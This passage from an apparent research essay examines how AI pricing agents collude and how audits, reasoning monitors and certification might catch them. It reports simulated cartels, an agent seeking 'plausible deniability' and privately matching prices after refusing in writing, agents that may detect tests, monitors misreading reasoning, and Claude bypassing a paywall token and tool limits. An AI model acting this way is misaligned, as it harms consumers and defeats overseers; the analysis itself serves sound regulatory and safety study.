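Because of this caution, safe tests don't flag any cartel whose behaviour could pass for competition. Nobody knows how much collusion they miss, but *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of older statistical tests, suggests that a clever cartel can be hard to tell from competition. It applies two tests to a known bid-rigging cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino. In a competitive market, two firms' bids should be unrelated after accounting for their costs, and the firms should respond to costs in the same way. These tests lack the guarantee of a safe test.

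| Result for pairs of firms | During the cartel | After the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Failed both tests | 4% | 8% |
| Failed neither test | 42% | 52% |

During the cartel, 58 percent of pairs failed at least one test, compared with 48 percent afterwards. A failure was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under collusion as under competition, which is the ratio Harrington borrowed from Kaplow. The study attributes the poor result to the sophistication of a cartel organised around efficiency. If a cartel gives each contract to the member that can do it most cheaply, bids will follow costs much as they would under competition.

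Failing even a safe test doesn't prove collusion. Chassang and Ortner point out that a firm may bid badly because it has misjudged its rivals or made a mistake. The guarantee covers firms that respond well to their rivals, which a learning agent often fails to do while it is still experimenting.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Language-model agents seem easier to audit because many of them write out their reasoning before setting a price. An inspector could search that reasoning for a plan to collude, much as a court looks for incriminating emails.

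*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes an experiment that casts doubt on this idea. The experimenters kept the small DeepSeek-R1 model's instructions the same but altered its internal activity while it reasoned, using several settings that ranged from more competitive to more collusive. From the most competitive setting to the most collusive, the average price rose from 1.494 to 1.766 and the profit gain rose from 0.01 to 0.78.

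The experimenters then showed the reasoning to a judge, another copy of the same model, and asked whether the agent was colluding. The judge's average probability of answering yes stayed between 32 and 34 percent at every setting. They also had seven models, some much larger, score the reasoning from 1 to 10 for likely collusion. No judge's scores rose appreciably with the agents' profits, and some fell. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave an average score of 7.6 to the reasoning of agents that priced almost competitively and 3.2 to that of the most collusive agents.

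The paper concludes that other models cannot detect the change from the reasoning, but Llama's average score fell at every step towards collusion. The text therefore did change along with the prices, but the judge misread it. When the experimenters asked about price increases instead of collusion, the average probability of a yes rose from 49.5 to 54.4 percent. A better judge might therefore find something in the reasoning that these judges missed. An inspector using today's judges could still clear the most collusive agents and accuse the most competitive ones.

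The judges did detect plans that the agents spelled out. When the experimenters told agents outright to collude, the DeepSeek judge's average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Reading what agents write can therefore uncover an explicit plan, and that plan may also reveal what the agent's owner asked for.

An agent's reasoning isn't enough to establish whether it is colluding, whether that reasoning looks innocent or suspicious. One passage that the judges considered collusive includes the line "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price". A competitive seller also follows its rival's price to some extent, so this line is weak evidence of collusion without the prices that followed it.

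The experimenters produced the mismatch artificially in one small model, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often. But they also found a mismatch using prompts alone. Among agents given a hint to cooperate, a notice that the government was monitoring their thoughts nearly doubled the profit gain, while the average probability of collusion the judge assigned rose only from 35.8 to 35.9 percent.

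Fish and colleagues changed their agents' written plans and measured the next price. This showed that written reasoning can also influence prices, which they could not have learned from reading the plans alone.

### A certificate before deployment

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that if neither an owner's instructions nor an agent's reasoning reliably reveals collusion, regulators should test behaviour. Firms would have to show that an agent prices competitively in simulated markets before they let it set prices in real ones. The paper doesn't design a full certificate but proposes four principles:

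1. The test markets must stay off the public internet and change often, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
2. Testers should judge agents by their prices and profits, not by their stated intentions. The agents must price sensibly near the competitive level as well as avoid excess profit.
3. Each agent should face many kinds of rivals, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
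4. The certificate should cover one fixed prompt template, and any extra instructions or retraining should void it.

The second principle closes a gap in any test based on profit alone. Such a test could pass agents that charge more than a monopolist would but earn little from it, as the small DeepSeek model sometimes did.

The fourth principle makes a certificate reliable but short-lived. A shop whose optimising model rewrites the agent's instructions, as in Tian's experiment, would need a new certificate after each revision. If a supplier updated its model every few months, all its customers would need new certificates each time. The paper mentions broader certificates covering a model across many uses, but it doesn't settle how broad a certificate should be. GPT-5.4 illustrates the risk of a broad certificate, because it priced less competitively when its prompt didn't include a ban.

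An agent might also recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were in a laboratory and cut their emissions only there. A language model could likewise price competitively in a market that looks like an experiment and raise its prices in a real one. Asking the model whether it has noticed the test may not help, because its answers and stated reasoning don't necessarily match how it sets prices. The paper suggests looking for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity instead, but doesn't test this method.

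The test markets may also differ from the real one. Hartline and colleagues raise this objection to simulated tests in general, because a pricing program takes in far more kinds of data than an inspector can try. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can "show the presence of bugs but never … show their absence".

The position paper replies that the same objection would apply to any simulation, and that simple markets probably understate the problem because real ones have steady rivals and predictable seasons that help sellers coordinate. In its experiments, random changes in demand made little difference to the profit gain, which was 0.44 without them and 0.46 when demand varied by up to 50 percent.

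However, the evidence on other differences is mixed. In the experiments of Bichler and colleagues, changing the agents' set-up was enough to bring prices from high to nearly competitive, so a certificate earned with one set-up would be weak evidence about another. A certifier would also have to start some markets at high prices, whereas the position paper's markets all began close to the competitive price.

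Some critics consider certification unfair, because people don't need permission to watch their rivals and price accordingly. The position paper answers that the law tolerates this in people only because tacit collusion is difficult for them and hard to prove in court. It argues that this justification does not extend to agents that can coordinate easily.

### What each test has to observe

| Test | What the tester needs | Possible false alarms | Possible misses |
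|---|---|---|---|
| Regret audit | The seller's price probabilities, prices and sales, and a range of costs | Sellers that experiment too little, price badly or invest in future customers | Sellers whose prices would be competitive at a higher cost |
| Safe test for auctions | The bids of all firms and the auction rules | Firms that misjudge their rivals | Cartels whose bids could be competitive |
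| Reading the reasoning | The agent's written reasoning | Agents that discuss rivals' prices but compete | Agents whose reasoning gives nothing away |
| Certification | The agent, its prompt and a set of simulated markets | Agents that go wrong only in the test markets | Agents that recognise the test or behave differently in real markets |

A certifier designs the test market, so it knows the competitive price exactly, but it learns about real customers only indirectly. An auditor has the prices that customers paid but must allow for uncertainty about costs. An agent that behaves well only during tests could fool the certifier but not the auditor, because the audit covers the agent's ordinary work. A regulator could therefore certify an agent first and audit it once it is in use.

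Chassang and Ortner suggest that an owner could help an agent pass such an audit, without redesigning it, by putting it inside a "pricing wrapper". This simple program records the agent's recommended prices and the resulting profits. It follows the agent's recommendation unless, according to its records, another price would have earned more in the current round, and it guarantees vanishing regret. The wrapper doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its recommendation, so it could work with a language model. It could also supply the random prices and recorded probabilities that an auditor needs.

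Chassang and Ortner leave open how long a wrapper would take to work in a realistic market. An agent that sets a new price every minute makes about 526,000 decisions a year. It would need about 32,000 years to complete the 17 billion rounds in the earlier example, and few owners will use the same model for more than a year or two.

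## Whether agents keep the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose

Every rule considered so far leaves some way to keep prices high. A ban on messages doesn't cover sellers that only watch each other's prices, and a price cap doesn't stop them from lowering quality together. Some people conclude that these rules were badly drafted and that better ones would cover the missing conduct. Others conclude that a capable agent told to make money will work around any written rule, so better drafting only changes how it does so.

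The two views imply different results when someone rewrites the rule. If the problem was poor wording, coordination should fall once the rule covers what the agents are doing, and stay down. If agents work around rules, coordination should fall for a while and then return through behavior the new wording still allows. Agents would also start doing things they had not done before. For example, a seller that had never changed quality might begin to lower it soon after a price cap took effect.

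High prices under a rule are not enough to show that an agent evaded it, because the agent may have misunderstood the rule or continued doing something the rule never covered.

### Airlines and spectrum bidders

In the early 1990s American airlines sent their fares to their jointly owned clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents and the other airlines. An airline could file a higher fare to take effect in, for example, two weeks, wait to see whether its rivals filed the same increase, and withdraw its own if they didn't. No passenger had to pay the proposed fare in the meantime, so the airline lost almost no money by proposing it.

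The Department of Justice sued, and a 1994 consent decree stopped the airlines from announcing most fare changes in advance. They could still change a fare with immediate effect, and every rival would see it. An airline could raise a fare on a Friday evening, when few people buy tickets, and withdraw the increase by Monday if nobody followed. It would lose a few sales but could still test whether rivals would match the increase, much as it had with advance announcements.

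In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010), the economist Amalia Miller studied fares before and after the case. Fares fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement. We would expect this if the airlines had found another way to coordinate, but also if they had cut fares only while they were under investigation, in which case the decree itself may never have had much effect.

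The outcome was better in spectrum auctions. Bidders in the American auctions of the 1990s used two kinds of signal. One was the coded bid, such as Omnipoint's, described earlier. The other was the retaliating bid, in which a company outbid on one licence would bid on another that its rival wanted, as a warning to back off. Cramton and Schwartz, in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002), found that only a small fraction of bidders commonly used these signals, but they won more than 40 percent of the spectrum on sale and paid significantly less for it.

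The Federal Communications Commission, which ran the auctions, then made bidders choose from a short list of amounts, so they could no longer put messages in the spare digits of their bids. They could still retaliate with round-number bids, as long as the rival knew who was bidding. In later auctions the commission also hid bidders' names during bidding. In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2009), Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and cautiously concluded that the changes had limited tacit collusion.

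The airlines got around their redraft, but apparently the bidders did not. The commission owned the channel the bidders were using and could close it without hurting anyone. The airlines' channel was the list of current fares, which passengers need to see. This suggests that a redraft's success depends at least partly on whether the rule-maker can close the channel, and not only on how determined the sellers are.

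### Cartels that nobody had forbidden

AI agents often fix prices when they get the chance. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that did not forbid price fixing, and much of it concerns explicit collusion, so it shows what agents are inclined to do but very little about whether they would evade a ban.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would serve which niche.

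The experimenters then removed all direct channels, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic mentions no instruction against coordinating, so the agents had no rule to evade, though their switch from private channels to public prices looks like the airlines' response to the decree.

Matching prices are also ambiguous evidence of coordination. Sellers of identical products would match to the penny too if they competed down to cost, and the post doesn't report the prices. Agents that run on the same model may also match because they reason alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the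 same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Similar reasoning can evidently prevent cooperation as well as support it.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has reported that a series of models formed price cartels while running simulated vending-machine businesses. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages stock, orders, prices and negotiations with suppliers for a simulated year. In the competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. The prompt for one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to a profile titled *Andon Labs*.

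Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports price cartels among the misdeeds of three earlier Claude models and finds that Claude Opus 4.8 still formed them, though less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

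Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs adjusted for this and found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

The cartels did not always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 started to coordinate on prices when they learned they would compete on the same street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and soon undercut it. Opus 5 also broke truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An agent that pursues only profit will sometimes break its promises to other sellers too, so a willingness to form cartels does not mean that prices stay high.

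### How the agents justified it

The agents' written reasoning is more useful here than the counts, because some agents wondered whether a rule applied. Opus 4.8 noticed that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour and considered whether anyone might report it. It decided that "tacit price coordination isn't flagged as against rules here", agreed to the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. In another case, it turned down a proposal because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules".

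The model colluded when it found no rule and declined when it suspected one, which seems to support the view that the problem is how the rule is drafted. But it also called the arrangement "tacit" when it was about to agree to it by message. Under a rule against explicit collusion, the same agent might call an emailed agreement something else and go ahead. Andon Labs also thinks Opus 4.8 declined because it feared the consequences, not on ethical grounds, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ethics and integrity. If so, the agent might obey a written ban only while it thinks somebody is checking.

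Fable 5 came closer to evasion in one run, where it stated a rule against price-fixing and then looked for a way to describe price-fixing that would not sound like a breach. It first wrote that price-fixing was "off the table" because it was unethical and illegal, even in a simulation. Later, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and wrote that this "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible deniability".

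NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes another case, in which Fable 5 refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. This example fits the question best of all those from the vending simulations, because the agent could match prices without breaking the wording of a ban on agreements, much as the law allows human sellers to do. But it is a single anecdote, and we can't say whether customers would have lost anything without knowing how high the prices were.

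These agents often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 sometimes gave this as a reason why its actions hurt nobody. The same agent might be more careful with real customers, or it might just write less about its reasons.

### A rule that agents could not keep

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports an experiment outside markets that did give its agents a rule, and it is the most detailed experiment on what happens after agents start breaking one. Two agents, Alice and Bob, checked pieces of computer code. After each task they exchanged two short messages each, then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept work only on the basis of its partner's complete log, a record of every step the partner had taken. But the logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message could hold only 200, so the agents could comply only by rejecting everything.

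An agent earned 10 points for correctly judging its partner's work and another 10 when the partner correctly judged the agent's work. Most of the work was sound, so accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Without this reward, paired agents never both accepted in the same episode. With it, many pairs came to accept each other's summaries, sometimes after agreeing explicitly in the chat and sometimes after one agent quietly relaxed the rule.

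Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models, at the point where they had both accepted for the second time, and then resumed each saved history under different conditions. The figures are the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
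| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping the reward made little difference to two of the models. A Gemini agent, told that it would earn nothing more, recalled that "strict adherence led to failure" and accepted again. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy did not stop the other from accepting. With the reward stopped, the fresh copies never accepted, but the agents that kept their memories still did in 73, 99 and 56 percent of their verdicts.

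The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but this may not mean that fines fail in general, because the penalty was small. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that its partner's work is correct. Without the penalty, accepting earns it 9.5 points on average and rejecting earns 0.5. With the penalty, accepting loses 0.5 points on average and rejecting still earns 0.5. The agent would therefore gain only one point per episode by switching to rejection, and it had four episodes to notice. The penalties in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' schedule, which did reduce market division, took at least 35 percent of a round's profit and came with an explanation to firms.

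An explanation seems to matter a good deal for some models. When a message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell in all 15 histories. DeepSeek's fell much less, and Gemini's drop could be due to chance. In a small pilot with database questions instead of code, mutual acceptance fell to 1 of 25 episodes as soon as GPT-6-Luna learned that the reward had ended.

Repairing the channel worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in Bob's work. The formerly colluding agents accepted 0, 0 and 2 of 45 faulty pieces, about the same as agents with no memory of colluding. They started checking properly again without a penalty or a monitor.

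These agents openly broke the wording of the rule but arguably served its purpose, since they still looked for evidence that the work was sound, so it would be a stretch to call any of this evasion. Further tests on GPT-6-Luna support this reading. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, colluding agents told the truth all 60 times, even though their partner lost 10 points as a result. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. When a new rule required only the last line of the test output, which fits in a message, they quoted it 55 times out of 60 and never accepted work without it.

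This evidence suggests that the rule was badly written, and the agents behaved well once someone fixed it. The constitution for quantity-setting firms may have been just as impossible to obey. But a market differs from the verification game, where an honest verdict earned as much as a collusive one once the logs fit. Two sellers who could easily obey a ban by charging 1.473 would still earn more by charging 1.925, however the ban was worded.

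### Restrictions as obstacles

Better evidence that some agents work around restrictions comes from agents acting alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around obstacles on real websites. In some cases they bypassed a token or fee that controlled access to data, and in others they used URL shorteners to get around limits in their tool for opening pages.

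One of the fee cases involved vote counts from the US state of Georgia. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude, without authorisation, requested a token and used it to query a dashboard whose data are normally sold for a fee. The totals were public information, and Claude did not see or change any voter's record.

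Using shortened addresses looks most like obeying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If the tool checked the address but not the page it led to, the agent passed the check with a shortened address and still reached the page. A seller that lowers quality under a price cap does something similar.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's report gives no number of incidents, no number of transcripts reviewed and no share of runs. This omission is the report's main weakness for the present question. Staff searched a large body of records for unintended actions and found some, so we know that workarounds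 happen, but not whether they happen in one run in ten or one in a million.

A technical obstacle also differs from a ban. An agent that meets a missing token may treat finding one as part of the task. An instruction such as "do not get this data without paying" would make that interpretation harder to justify. The cases in the report make it plausible that an agent would treat a ban on coordination as another obstacle, but they don't test this.

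### Agents that stop, and agents that go too far

Several results suggest that agents were not looking for loopholes. GPT-5.5 never accepted a price-fixing proposal in the Arena, though no rule that we know of forbade it. Opus 4.8 declined when it only suspected that there was a rule. When told not to collude, GPT-5.4 priced at the competitive level, and GPT-5-mini priced so far below it that it gave up nine-tenths of its competitive profit, which an agent looking for a loophole would be unlikely to do.

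Not every failure of a written ban looks like evasion. The small DeepSeek model raised its prices after the instruction to avoid collusion, but it also raised them when told to maximise demand, and its profits fell. An agent evading the ban should have profited from doing so. The idea that a high-priced seller could pass an audit by reporting false costs also rests only on calculations so far.

The evidence for over-compliance is also limited. Nobody tested how GPT-5-mini would respond if told to stop setting prices that cost its owner money. The ban was new to the agents, the runs were short, and nothing pushed them to look for another way to earn the lost profit, though a real owner would do so fairly quickly.

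The results support the drafting view in the cases tested so far, since capable models mostly changed their behaviour when given a clear rule they could follow. But the tests have been easy. The airlines, by contrast, had years to find a substitute for advance announcements, and their profits depended on it. Cahyono rewrote a rule that agents had already adapted to, but they could obey the new one without giving up any reward, and the test lasted only three episodes.

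### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would put the same agents under successively broader wordings, with and without enforcement. The standard duopoly would do, with two additions. Sellers could email each other, and they could lower the quality of their product as well as change its price, so that they had more than one way to coordinate. The wordings might run as follows:

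| Instruction to each seller | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No rule | Everything |
| Do not discuss prices with competitors | Signals in posted prices |
| Do not agree on prices by any means, including signals | High prices held for fear of retaliation |
| Do not keep a price high because a rival might retaliate | Lowering quality together |
| Choose the price and quality that would earn most this round if rivals changed nothing | Very little in this market |

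The last wording is roughly the order that Turner thought no human seller could follow. Half of the runs under each rule would have no enforcement. In the other half, a program would check for the conduct named in the instruction and impose a penalty larger than the profit from that conduct.

The test depends on the order in which conduct changes. Suppose two sellers have been emailing each other and charging 1.80, a price index of 0.72, when the second wording takes effect. If they stop emailing and the price falls to about 1.47, the rule worked as drafted. If they stop emailing but keep the price at 1.80 by matching each other's posted prices, which they had not done before, they have worked around it. The experimenter would then introduce the third wording and observe the sellers again. On the drafting view, the price should fall under one of the wordings in the table and stay down under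 every later one. If agents work around rules, the price should fall after each new wording and then recover as the sellers form a new habit. They should turn to quality only after the other routes have closed.

Enforcement would show whether an agent accepts a rule or fears the consequences of breaking it. If it accepts the rule, it should behave the same whether or not anyone checks. If it fears the consequences, as Andon Labs suspects of Opus 4.8, it should comply only when there is a penalty, and perhaps only in the ways the program measures.

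Cahyono's method of saving a history and resuming it under different conditions would suit this well, because the same pair of sellers could face every wording with the same past. But when he piloted it in a market, using GPT-6-Luna in the standard duopoly, fresh sellers opened near the highest price allowed, above the monopoly level. Replacing colluding sellers with fresh ones therefore raised prices, and Cahyono could not tell persistent collusion from a model that prices high by default. The experimenter would first need a model that prices competitively when it has no one to coordinate with. It would also help to give some agents an irrelevant rule of the same length, in case extra text alone disturbs their pricing, as it seems to have done with the small DeepSeek model.

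The experiment would need only about 180 runs. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would take about 20 runs per condition, and there would be nine conditions: each of the four rules with and without enforcement, plus one condition without a rule.

In a harder version of the test, after each new wording of the ban, a second model would repeatedly rewrite the sellers' instructions to raise profit, as in Tian's experiment, with the ban itself fixed. An agent that obeys a new rule at first may still drift towards a loophole after fifty rounds of tuning, even if no single revision looks like a decision to evade the rule. If that happened, both sides would be partly right, and it would be useful to measure how much tuning it takes before agents find a loophole in each wording.

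## Whether a rule on each agent can govern what they do together

Coordination involves several agents, but a rule on each agent constrains them only one at a time. People who favor regulating the agent expect the market to become competitive once enough sellers comply. Others think customers can pay too much even when every seller obeys the rule. If they are right, a regulator would have to act on the group, for example by changing which sellers are in it.

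Some rules, but not all, control market prices when every seller obeys them. If every seller obeys a price cap, no customer pays more than the cap, and if both sellers in the duopoly have no swap regret, prices approach 1.473. But sellers that all obey a rule against retaliation can still get stuck at a high price because none of them has tried a lower one.

### When only some sellers comply

A single seller with a no-regret learner can end up charging nearly the monopoly price if its only rival draws prices at random from a well-chosen distribution. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens with more sellers. In its model, $N$ sellers with no costs offer identical products, the cheapest offer wins the sale, and the highest possible price is 1. The sellers start with collusive strategies that none would gain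 by abandoning. One seller then switches to a no-regret learner, which represents a person setting prices by hand.

Suppose the seller that earns the least makes the switch. It earned at most $1/N$ before, because the sellers earn at most 1 between them. It cannot earn more afterwards, or it would have gained by switching in the first place. But a no-regret learner earns a good share of whatever high prices its rivals leave it to undercut. If it earns so little, the market price must be low:

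$$\text{market price} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ln N + 1}{N}$$

This is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.60 with four and 0.33 with ten.

The result depends on which seller switches and on the others keeping their old strategies. If the highest earner switches, the price may stay close to 1. If the other sellers can choose new strategies once they know who complies, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are, because they are no longer committed to the punishments that kept the compliant seller's profit low. Agents that keep learning would probably adapt in this way.

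High prices are harder to sustain when several sellers comply. If $M \ge 2$ sellers comply, the price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$ whatever the others do, which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. A mandate on learning therefore doesn't need to cover every seller in a large market. In a market with only two or three sellers, even full compliance with this weaker, external guarantee allows high prices, and coordination is easiest in such markets.

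### Sellers that differ from each other

Sellers also differ in ways that no rule requires, and these differences alone might prevent coordination. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the standard duopoly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They changed one seller at a time and ran each pairing ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run.

| Sellers | Final price | Above competitive price | Price index |
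|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | 10% | 0.32 |
| One with, one without the rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% | 0.23 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that no longer learns | 1.506 | 2% | 0.07 |
| One patient, one Q-learner that still learns | 1.583 | 8% | 0.24 |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.775 | 21% | 0.67 |

The result on data access is the most relevant to policy, because a regulator can restrict data. Keppo and colleagues explain it by the risk of detection. If a rival notices a price cut with probability $\rho$ and then punishes it forever, two sellers can hold the monopoly price in our duopoly as long as

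$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{7.42}{7.42 + 11.46\,\rho}.$$

With the discount factor of 0.95 in the agents' prompts, the rival would need to notice only about one price cut in thirty. A seller can notice more than that from its own sales, so the theory correctly predicts that prices would fall but doesn't explain why they fell so far. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without data chose a price of 1.60 early on and kept it. The other seller tried 1.65, saw no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. These two sellers seem to have failed to find a higher price together, which is a different problem from being unable to defend one.

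The Q-learner results are less reassuring than they look. Prices in those pairs never settled, so the table gives the lower of the two final prices. The test was also short. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained Q-learners new partners, profits collapsed at first too, and took far more than 1,000 rounds to recover.

Differences in model size hardly lowered the price, though the sellers took 458 rounds on average to settle instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues give an example in which the larger model leads and the smaller one follows. The larger model kept its price near 1.82 for the first few hundred rounds and often wrote about avoiding a price war, while the smaller one experimented more. Once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one dropped to 1.75 and stayed there. At prices of 1.75 for the larger model and 1.80 for the smaller, they earn 34.3 and 29.9 a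 round.

All these comparisons start from DeepSeek's fairly moderate prices. With GPT-5-mini, even the pairs of agents that differed in patience or data charged more than a monopolist would.

Adding sellers had a mixed effect. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, although competition between more sellers should push prices lower. Recalculating the benchmarks from the same demand formula makes the results look worse:

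| Sellers | Final price | Above two-seller benchmark | Correct competitive price | Above it | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.000 | 36% | 1.370 | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.632 | 11% | 1.331 | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.514 | 3% | 1.312 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. The figure for five sellers is again the lowest final price, so the average was higher. Customers were worse off with three sellers than with two, though adding more sellers eventually helped them.

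### Four model families in one market

Lee also mixed the Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models in markets of four sellers. Lee tested all eleven combinations: four in which one model controlled every seller, six in which two models controlled two each, and one in which each model controlled one. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

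| Mixed market | Price | Single-model average | Profit gain | Single-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
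| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Lee concludes that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion, because sellers earned more in some mixed markets and less in others, and only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive. The price results are more encouraging. Customers paid less than the single-model average in all seven mixed markets, though the difference was negligible for Gemini and Claude. Much of the difference comes from single-model markets where prices had drifted above the monopoly level, at which point a fall in price can raise profit. Lee did not test the price differences for significance, and used the cheapest model each company offered, with reasoning set as low as possible.

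Opening prices explain much of the pattern. In every run, all Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing their prices, and when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. Prices stayed roughly where the early rounds had left them, and that level was higher in markets that opened at 3.00.

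When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept prices up, charging 1.85 on average to DeepSeek's 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. Lee points out that a regulator would find that the seller that led prices up had gained little and that the biggest winner had only followed. In Keppo and colleagues' example, however, the leader was also the one that undercut and earned more, so there is no simple way to tell from profits who was responsible.

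Bichler and colleagues found an even less orderly arrangement between two language-model agents selling identical products. One set a price each round using a full record of the market. The other used a summary to choose the probability of charging each price, and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first set a high price, and the second learned to charge somewhat less. The first occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both agents kept theirs above cost.

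### Evidence from real markets

In Assad and co-authors' study of German petrol stations, margins rose only when both local competitors adopted pricing software. This is still the best field evidence that outcomes depend on the group. A regulator looking at only one station would have seen it buy the software, whether or not its competitor had done the same.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that sellers may need similar algorithms to coordinate, and offer their Q-learner experiments as an explanation. But the petrol station evidence only shows a difference between one adopter and two. It doesn't show that the two needed the same program, and a station whose manager sets prices by hand is a poor substitute for one that uses different software.

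Other work suggests that partial adoption can be enough to raise prices. Lee's review cites Brown and MacKay, who find that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology, and Musolff, who documents pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Results from laboratory markets that mix people and programs differ. According to Collina and colleagues, two experiments found higher prices as more sellers used AI agents, while Schauer and Schnurr found that mixed markets could have lower prices than all-human markets because people and programs had trouble coordinating.

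### Copies that choose alike

The hardest case for a rule on conduct is a market where several sellers run the same model. When four Gemini sellers all opened at 3.00, they had no history to react to and no way to communicate. They set the same price because they were copies of one model. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, the price then stayed at 3.00.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same choice in settings other than markets. They gave models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as which of five times of the week to pick. One version of the instructions asked for a choice and mentioned no one else. Another promised a reward only if a partner chose the same option. The score is the probability that two answers match, multiplied by the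 number of options, so random choices score 1.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

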